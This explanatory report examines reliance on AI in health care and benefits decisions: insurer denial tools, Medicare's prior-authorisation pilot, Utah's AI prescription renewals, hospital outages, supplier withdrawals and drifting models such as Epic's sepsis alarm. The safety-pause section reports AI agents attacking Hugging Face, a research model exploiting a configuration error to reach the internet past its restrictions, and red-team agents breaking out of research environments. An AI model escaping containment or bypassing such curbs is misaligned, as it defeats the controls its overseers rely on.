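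The plaintiffs' widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate is based on the share of appealed denials that the company reversed. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. The figures would still be alarming, because they would mean that almost nobody used the remedy that was supposed to catch mistakes.

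The tool also may not be the main cause. The newsletter reports that federal investigators looked at appeals over nursing-home stays and found that insurers had reversed about 95% of the appealed denials overall and 97% of those processed by naviHealth, the subsidiary that built nH Predict. This small difference suggests that insurers deny such care too readily with or without the tool.

UnitedHealthcare says that medical directors make all coverage decisions and that the tool only helps staff and families plan care, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In February 2025 the judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' arguments, but let two claims about the insurance contract proceed. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose how it built the tool and whether it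 intended the tool to replace doctors. By October the plaintiffs were still working towards a class action, and no court had decided whether the company had used the tool to deny care improperly.

### Preapproval in Medicare

In January 2026, the US government began its own experiment in the part of Medicare that it runs directly. Doctors there had rarely needed *prior authorisation*, which is an insurer's agreement, given before treatment, to pay for it. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot, doctors in six states must either get it or face a review before Medicare pays for treatments that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse. Six companies use AI to help handle the requests, but only a licensed clinician can recommend not paying (Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*).

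Medicare had a real spending problem to address. It spent $10.3 billion in 2024 on skin substitutes, one of the treatments covered, and the average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years, according to a KFF finding cited by Financial Express. But HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) reports that the companies earn a share of the savings from denied claims. Medicare has said it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, though a penalty based on appeals will be weak if patients seldom appeal.

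Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states in the prior authorization pilot with the rest of the country before and after its launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other treatments covered fell by 19.5% (HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026)). The researchers can't yet tell whether patients missed wasteful treatment or necessary care. They also can't isolate the effect of AI, since having to ask permission probably reduces treatment even when people handle all the requests.

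The delays are better established. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing. They show that within three months officials had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans over problems such as late responses and technical failures. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had been getting spinal injections for years, spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval.

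In June a House of Representatives committee voted to cut off the pilot's funding (National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026)), but that vote alone does not end the programme.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's use of AI to renew prescriptions is closer to personal delegation, because patients choose to make the request. Since the start of the year, people with chronic conditions have been able to pay $4 to have a system from the company Doctronic review their history, ask them questions and renew a prescription. It covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD medication and injections (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). State and federal law don't allow AI to do this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready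 to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal the AI recommends. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results after five months as percentages, which are converted below to counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information first |
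| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 found this overcautious |

Once the AI works alone, about 65 patients in 1,000 would get a renewal that a doctor would have held back, for instance to see a laboratory result first. Most of them might come to no harm, and some patients would otherwise have run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. The state's figures don't include what happened to patients, so they can't show whether the AI would prevent more harm than it causes. Doctronic's claim that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases doesn't show this either, because the company did the review itself and the cases came from urgent care.

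Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement for the state's AI prescription pilot only after it was signed. In April the board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still checking every recommendation. In July the board still wanted the pilot halted (Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*).

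### How much does a signature add?

UnitedHealthcare, Medicare and Utah all answered their critics by pointing to the doctors who sign off on decisions. The protection a signature gives depends on what the signer can do.

One limit on human review is time. A separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, nobody read the patients' files. Even with a few minutes per case, a busy reviewer is likely to accept the software's answer because of automation bias.

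Reviewers may also lack the information they need to disagree. The Dutch officials could not see why a parent had a high score. The doctors in Utah judged renewals from what the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing a question it had failed to ask. Their 91% agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had interviewed the patients themselves.

Reviewers also have an incentive to agree with the software, because they can then move on to the next case, while disagreeing means writing down their reasons and possibly missing a target. If the 1% target at naviHealth worked as the newsletter describes, staff risked discipline when their own judgement led them to miss it.

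The signature also affects who gets the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, although she had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. If a nurse has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each. If one of them harms a patient, the record will show her name and not that of the manager who set the quota.

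Institutions can assign responsibility for automated decisions to someone else. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor. But Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds Utah's contract unclear about how accountable the company would be if a prescribing error injured someone.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

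Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Article 22 might have covered neither company, since SCHUFA only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The applicant would then have had no effective protection, because the lender might not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

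By that reasoning, a risk score that officials nearly always follow could count as a decision even if an official signs every letter. Whether it does would depend largely on evidence of how often officials depart from the score. The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

People can use the right to human review only if they know about a decision and have the energy to contest it. Insurers running private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023, and patients appealed only about 12% of those denials, although more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but having one would not solve this problem. The Robodebt appeals also showed that a person can win her own case without changing the method that produced the error. Stopping the method takes a regulator or a court that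 can look at many cases together.

### Are people any better?

Supporters of automation can reply that human decisions are slow, inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, and the evidence for this is strong. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55%, far more than executives had expected. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88%. Applicants can't see or contest such differences any more easily than they can contest a score.

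Software might also make better decisions than people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. They estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Judges may have had aims that the algorithm did not account for. Still, the results suggest that people can also be jailed needlessly when humans make the decisions.

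Prejudice is easier to find in software than in an official's judgment, at least for someone with access to the software. The Dutch regulator could identify citizenship as an indicator in the model, but would have had no such record of an official's distrust of foreign names. An institution removes that advantage if it keeps the model secret, as the Dutch tax administration did for years.

This evidence would not have justified Robodebt, which was consistent but wrong. Institutions need to compare software with the people it would replace on the same cases, counting both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. They also need to include the cost of correcting mistakes, which in Australia exceeded the total amount the scheme was meant to recover.

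Institutions could keep much of the speed of automation by letting software approve simple requests and leaving every refusal to a person with time to examine it. This suits insurance better than prescribing, where a wrong approval can injure the patient. Cohere Health, which runs the Medicare pilot in Texas, says it already uses its technology only to automate approvals. Yet HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* cites an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62% of requests there were approved at the first attempt. The remaining patients have to wait for a person, so the institution needs enough staff to review their requests. In Ohio, the pilot aims to answer requests within 72 hours, but an executive at a group of urologists estimated that they took two weeks.

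## What happens when the AI is suddenly unavailable?

If an insurer leaves routine approvals to software and the software stops, staff have to handle every request, and there are probably too few staff to do it. The harm depends mostly on how long the system is down and whether anyone nearby still has a working one.

### How a system can disappear

| Cause | Warning | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
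| Technical outage | None | Hours, sometimes days |
| Cyberattack | None | Days to weeks |
| Supplier's decision | Often weeks or months | Permanent |
| Bankruptcy | Days to months | Permanent unless a buyer steps in |
| Legal order | Varies | Until the supplier complies or a court lifts it |
| Safety pause | Little or none | Unknown when it starts |

Bankruptcies and legal orders have already interrupted AI services. Babylon, a digital health company known for its AI symptom checker, collapsed in 2023. Its American business closed, but another company bought its British business and kept it running. That same year, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

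Researchers have hardly studied long AI outages in hospitals. The nearest evidence comes from failures of ordinary hospital computer systems.

### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to software that protects computers in large organisations. Windows computers that installed it crashed. They couldn't be repaired remotely, so someone had to go to each one.

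*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a team that was already monitoring US hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware. Every few hours, the team checked whether the hospitals' servers responded. Straight after the update, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had disruptions. Some would have had a fault that day anyway, but probably few, since one of the team's two scans recorded about six failures on an ordinary day and 128 on 19 July.

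Of the 1,098 affected services, the researchers linked 239 directly to patient care, including systems for reading records, viewing scans and monitoring babies during labour. Another 631 were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most disruptions ended within six hours, though about 8% lasted more than two days.

The study covered only hospitals that use records software from one company, Epic. A server that doesn't respond to outsiders may still work inside the hospital, and the researchers had no data on what happened to patients. The American Hospital Association reported that day, in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), that some hospitals had noticed little or no effect, while others had delayed or cancelled procedures or sent patients elsewhere.

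### When a shared supplier fails

A hospital can lose a service while its own computers still work. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that passes claims and payments between US insurers, pharmacies and hospitals. The company disconnected its systems to contain the attack, which cut off its customers. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delayed authorisations, and 94% reported financial effects. Hospitals were asking for financial help at the time, so they had a reason to stress the damage, but the attack clearly affected many organisations besides Change Healthcare.

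Later that year, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death.

Both companies were single points of failure for many customers. A company that supplied AI to hundreds of hospitals would be one too, and if its system failed, individual hospitals could do little to speed up the repair.

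### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. Hospitals that have to use downtime procedures after a successful attack rely on them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Most of the CrowdStrike disruptions were far shorter.

*Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), the main study of deaths, links ransomware attacks on US hospitals to the records of Medicare patients. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that deaths in hospital rose by 34–38% among patients already there when an attack began. Straw and colleagues cite the team's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths in total between 2016 and 2021, or about one a month. Deaths among patients outside the Medicare data would add to that total.

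An earlier working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces*, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals and explains the method. Patients in hospital on the day of an attack tend to be sicker than those who went home in the preceding weeks, because sicker patients stay longer and so are more likely to be there on any given day. The researchers therefore calculated the same difference at hospitals that weren't under attack and subtracted it.

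The result depends on the comparison hospitals. The death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, relative to other hospitals in the same state, but this increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.07). Relative to hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points, or 36%. The working paper calls this second comparison less ideal because most attacks came late in the study period. But the appendix to the published version, by Neprash and colleagues, uses later-attacked hospitals as controls, so the 34–38% may be towards the upper end of what the data support.

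The working paper also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, possibly because attacks delayed discharges and kept some dying patients in hospital instead of letting them go home or to a hospice. Hospital deaths would then rise without any more people dying. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since hospital deaths rose more (36–55%) in attacks that led hospitals to turn ambulances away or delay planned care. Harm from severe disruption would produce that pattern, although delayed discharges might too.

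A less convincing finding comes from England. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found higher mortality in 2017 at hospitals affected by the WannaCry ransomware. WannaCry disrupted hospitals for only about a week, which seems too short to have much effect on a whole year's deaths. The affected hospitals may already have had problems, such as old equipment.

Patients also suffer less if another hospital can take them. During the first week of an attack, the hospitals affected treated about a fifth fewer patients, and neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced emergency visits. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at these neighbouring hospitals, but the extra work did affect care. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments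 near a hospital group that was under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Patients waited longer, and more left without seeing a doctor.

Delays are most dangerous after a cardiac arrest. Straw and colleagues describe a study of hospitals next to one under attack, where the share of patients who survived an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The percentages are based on few patients, so the size of the fall is very uncertain, but the result shows how an average for all patients can hide harm to those who need help fastest.

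When a rural hospital's systems fail, there may be no other hospital close enough to help. The nearest working hospital was four to seven times farther away for rural hospitals under ransomware attack than for urban ones. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* concludes that equally large disruptions may therefore do more harm in rural areas. A city would have a similar problem if all its hospitals relied on the same supplier and that supplier failed.

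### Why a paper fallback fails without practice

Hospitals usually have paper forms ready for computer failures, but blank forms don't contain the information stored on the computer. In the cases that Straw and colleagues collected, cancer specialists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, and some lost the record of how much radiation their patients had already received. Staff also lost access to the instructions for treating urgent conditions, because these were on the hospital's internal website. They would probably have noticed this problem if they had practised working on paper for an afternoon.

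Working on paper also removes automatic checks. If staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. In intensive care, computers often calculate doses and adjust them as the patient's condition changes. When the computers are down, nurses have to do this by hand, and those who trained after their hospital went digital may never have done it.

Even people who know the procedure may be too slow. Suppose a laboratory normally sends 600 results a day automatically and now has to phone each one through. At three minutes a call, that takes 30 hours of staff time. If unpractised staff need five minutes because they don't know whom to call or have to check names twice, it takes 50 hours. The backlog delays treatment even if every result is correct.

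These cases show how fallbacks fail, but not how much hospitals would benefit from practice, since none of them compares hospitals that had rehearsed with hospitals that had not. The review also took more than half of its 316 reported harms from Reddit posts, which are useful for discovering problems but not for measuring how common they are.

### How similar would an AI outage be?

Losing an AI system would usually do less harm today than losing a hospital's whole computer network. A doctor whose chatbot stops working still has the patient's records, the scans and a telephone. The difference will shrink as hospitals build AI into their records, which Mount Sinai has announced it will do.

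A clinic that cuts staff because AI has reduced its workload may struggle if the software fails. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, so a clinic staffed for that lower workload would need to do 79% more readings without it (100 instead of 56). Screening can be postponed for a few days, so an outage there would be less serious than one that delayed care for a patient with a suspected stroke.

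Records of AI outages contain little information about their effects on work. During a ChatGPT outage in June 2025, OpenAI received the first reports shortly after 8.30 a.m. Central European time and was still monitoring the recovery at 7.20 p.m. (Aktuálně.cz's *Jazykový model ChatGPT postihly výpadky, část potíží přetrvává*). Nearly 1,500 people reported the outage on the website Downdetector, compared with 16,000 for one the previous November. These are counts of complaints, so they don't establish whether a clinic or laboratory had to stop work.

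Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT provides better evidence, though only about programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so they can hardly have lost much skill, and the fall probably came from the sudden interruption. The recovery doesn't prove that they coped without AI, because the use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose.

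### How much a second system helps

An obvious precaution is to keep a second AI system. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of the year's 8,760 hours. If a second service is equally reliable and their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes.

The calculation changes if both services run on the same cloud, meaning the same rented computers in a data centre. Suppose the cloud is down 0.1% of the time. Both services then fail together for at least 8.8 hours a year, 40 times as long as the 13 minutes. If *c* is the share of time the cloud is down and *q* is the share of the remaining time when each service fails for its own reasons, the joint downtime is

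*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*².

For each service to be down 0.5% of the time in total, *q* must be about 0.4%, and both are then down at once for 8.9 hours a year. Adding a third service on the same cloud would cut this by only about eight minutes. Moving the second service to a separate cloud would remove nearly all the shared downtime, if the two services have nothing else in common that could fail.

In practice, it is hard to be sure that a backup AI service will keep working when the main one fails. Two medical chatbots with different names may send their questions to the same underlying model, and two clouds may run the same security software, as many unrelated organisations did when CrowdStrike's update failed. One service's failure can also cause the other's. If everyone switches to the backup at once, it may not have enough computing power, much as patients from a hospital hit by a cyberattack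 can fill a nearby emergency department.

The annual total also doesn't show how the downtime is spread. A clinic can probably cope with 44 one-hour outages spread over a year by postponing some work, but a single outage of nearly two days might force it to send patients away. So a hospital needs to know a supplier's longest likely outage as well as its average availability.

### When the supplier decides to stop

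In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had just bought. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken them before. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI set the cutoff for 12 November, the longest notice the contract provided for, and withheld future models in the meantime.

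Cursor's users had no part in the dispute, but they had alternatives. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor. Developers could also have used OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Such access to OpenAI's models protects users from a dispute between two companies, but not if OpenAI withdraws the model itself.

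The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then called Grok Build, with stronger protections on how they may be used (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind, so outsiders can't tell how much the protections or the loss of business influenced the decision. In practice, developers faced three months of uncertainty about a tool they used every day.

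Suppliers also routinely withdraw models. In June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that other companies' software would lose access to GPT-5 and several related models on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that programs still calling them will get an error, because OpenAI doesn't redirect the requests to a newer model. Customised versions stop on the same day. The replacements are more capable, but the one recommended for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input.

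Changing the model's name in a program may take a minute, but a hospital that has tested its software with GPT-5 would have to repeat the tests, because a model that performs better on average can still make new mistakes. Six months is probably enough to repeat them if someone at the hospital knows which of its products use GPT-5. The Finnish accountants got into trouble partly because nobody knew everything their old program did.

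### Who pays for a safety pause?

After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it has pledged to slow or stop developing or deploying systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. Stopping deployment would take a model away from people who use it.

OpenAI's pauses so far have mostly affected training. In August, it reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it intended to release. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training and also stopped "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the wording could have covered services that customers relied on.

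Work resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, refers to training and internal inference, which suggests that the pause mainly affected its own staff. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws before training resumed, which was a clear benefit of the pause. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

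A pause is harder to justify when many people would do badly without the model. Suppose a developer suspects a dangerous fault in a model already in use. By a simple calculation, the developer should pause the model if the probability of the fault times the harm it would do exceeds what users lose during the pause. In the earlier invented example, people scored 70 before they had the tool and score 85 with it. Assume a real fault would do harm worth 300 points per user.

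| Users' score without the tool | Loss during the pause | Pause if the fault is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (skills intact) | 15 | 5% |
| 62 (skills have declined) | 23 | about 8% |
| 40 (never learned the skill) | 45 | 15% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows, but a developer weighing the harm from a pause against the harm from a fault would need three times as much suspicion of a fault to pause it for people who never learned the skill. In this example, the suspicion needed depends on how badly each user would manage without the tool. The number of users alone makes no difference, because more users increase both harms in proportion.

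People who have lost their skills may also be slower to notice a fault, which the example leaves out. That would increase the harm of keeping the model running and strengthen the case for a pause. Deep dependence can therefore make both pausing and continuing more harmful. The developer may still lean towards continuing, because during a pause it loses revenue and hears from customers immediately, while nobody can identify the accidents that the pause prevented.

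A developer can reduce the disruption by withdrawing only part of a service. It could switch off a model's access to software tools but let it keep answering questions, or move users back to an older model without the suspected fault. Moving users back works only if the older model is still available and their software can run on it, which is less likely when developers routinely retire older models.

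## What happens when many people rely on AI that is wrong in the same way?

In a *silent failure*, the system keeps running and its output looks normal but is wrong. Unlike in an outage or a safety pause, when everyone knows the system is unavailable, nobody sees a reason to use the fallback. Such a failure can last for years, and if many institutions share the system, it affects people in all of them.

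### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often recognise the condition late. More than half of US hospitals use software made by Epic. In 2018 the company released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the medical record and raises an alarm when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

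Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who won't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

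According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the tool's alarm went off for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis later in their stay. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. Among 1,000 stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis, and the alarm would correctly flag only 20 to 25 of them. Doctors may have recognised many of the others without the alarm.

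The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from a disagreement about what counts as predicting sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could count as a correct prediction when a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after the doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition. The Michigan test is more relevant to a hospital that wants an early warning.

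Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere. The second is trained on each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same health systems.

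That is a clear improvement, but most alarms are still false. When the researchers set the new model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They also didn't test whether the model saves lives. And the study's definition of sepsis partly depends on doctors ordering antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alarm that prompts those orders is more likely to be counted as correct. The sepsis rate stayed about the same after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this distortion was small.

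### When the patients change

A model that worked well at first can get worse even if no one changes it. This is called *drift*, and it happens when patients or medical practice no longer resemble the data the model learned from. The Covid-19 pandemic changed both within weeks.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alarms from Epic's first model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first Covid patient. Daily alarms rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Some of the extra alarms may therefore have been correct, but the researchers didn't measure accuracy. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the alarms, and the hospital switched them off.

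Staff notice too many alarms much sooner than too few. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, an algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss with them what treatment they want. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that measured the decline, said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. A doctor who gets no prompt has nothing to question, and the hospital discovered the problem only through a routine check.

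Even a hospital that tracks an algorithm's accuracy may miss drift in its performance. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than five million veterans. The researchers treated the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as flagged.

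| Share of all veterans | Scored in 2016 | Scored in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then admitted or died | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| Flagged, but neither happened | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Not flagged, but admitted or died | 1.94% | 1.54% |
| Not flagged, and neither happened | 88.05% | 88.45% |
| Correct in total (first and fourth rows) | 89.87% | 89.87% |

Overall accuracy stayed the same, but the share of flagged veterans who were later admitted or died fell from about 18% to 14%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant 18,288 more false positives. The change did not show up in overall accuracy because that measure mostly reflects the many healthy people whom the algorithm correctly does not flag.

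The algorithm hadn't necessarily become worse at ranking people. The share of veterans who were admitted or died had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the algorithm still flagged the tenth with the highest scores, so more of the people it flagged were bound to be false positives. In both years it flagged about 48% of those who were later admitted or died. But its risk estimates had become less accurate for the veterans with the highest scores, who are most likely to get extra care because of it.

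### Why few hospitals would notice

Hospitals review the alarms they receive, but the worst errors are among patients for whom no alarm sounded. Finding those errors requires reviewing patients who seemed fine. Based on the Michigan figures, a review of 100 randomly chosen stays without an alarm would find about six cases of sepsis. That is a manageable amount of work, but someone has to decide to do it and repeat it as patients change.

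Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions don't routinely monitor their algorithms. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical care. At Stanford, checking two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. A large university hospital can do that for two models, though perhaps not for every model it uses, and a small rural hospital may have nobody qualified to do it.

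Small hospitals therefore have good reason to rely on tests done elsewhere. But a shared tool's accuracy varies between hospitals. Published AUCs for Epic's first model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. A reassuring result from a community hospital may therefore not apply to a cancer centre.

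### How a better tool can make a group worse off

If every institution tested its tools and bought the most accurate one, they might all end up with the same system. This would be an *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can lower the overall quality of their decisions, even if the algorithm never breaks down and is better than what each of them used before.

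In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person each firm hires. The figures are invented and use the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also discuss.

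| Firms using the algorithm | Hire by a firm with the algorithm | Hire by a firm with a recruiter | Both hires together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 62.1 | 124.1 |
| One | 63.6 | 61.5 | 125.1 |
| Both | 61.7 | – | 123.3 |

Each firm gets better hires by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The quality of its hires rises from 62.1 to 63.6 if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 61.5 to 61.7 if its rival uses the algorithm. So both adopt it, and both end up with worse hires (61.7) than when neither had it (62.1).

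The loss arises because the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would get an independent opinion, and that recruiter's favourite would often still be available. The theorem requires that this independent opinion be valuable and that the second firm do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, since a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is an algorithm more accurate than the human recruiters that both firms will adopt even though it makes them worse off overall.

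The theorem proves that such an algorithm exists, but not that real algorithms are like it. In the example, the joint loss is under 1%, and a much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

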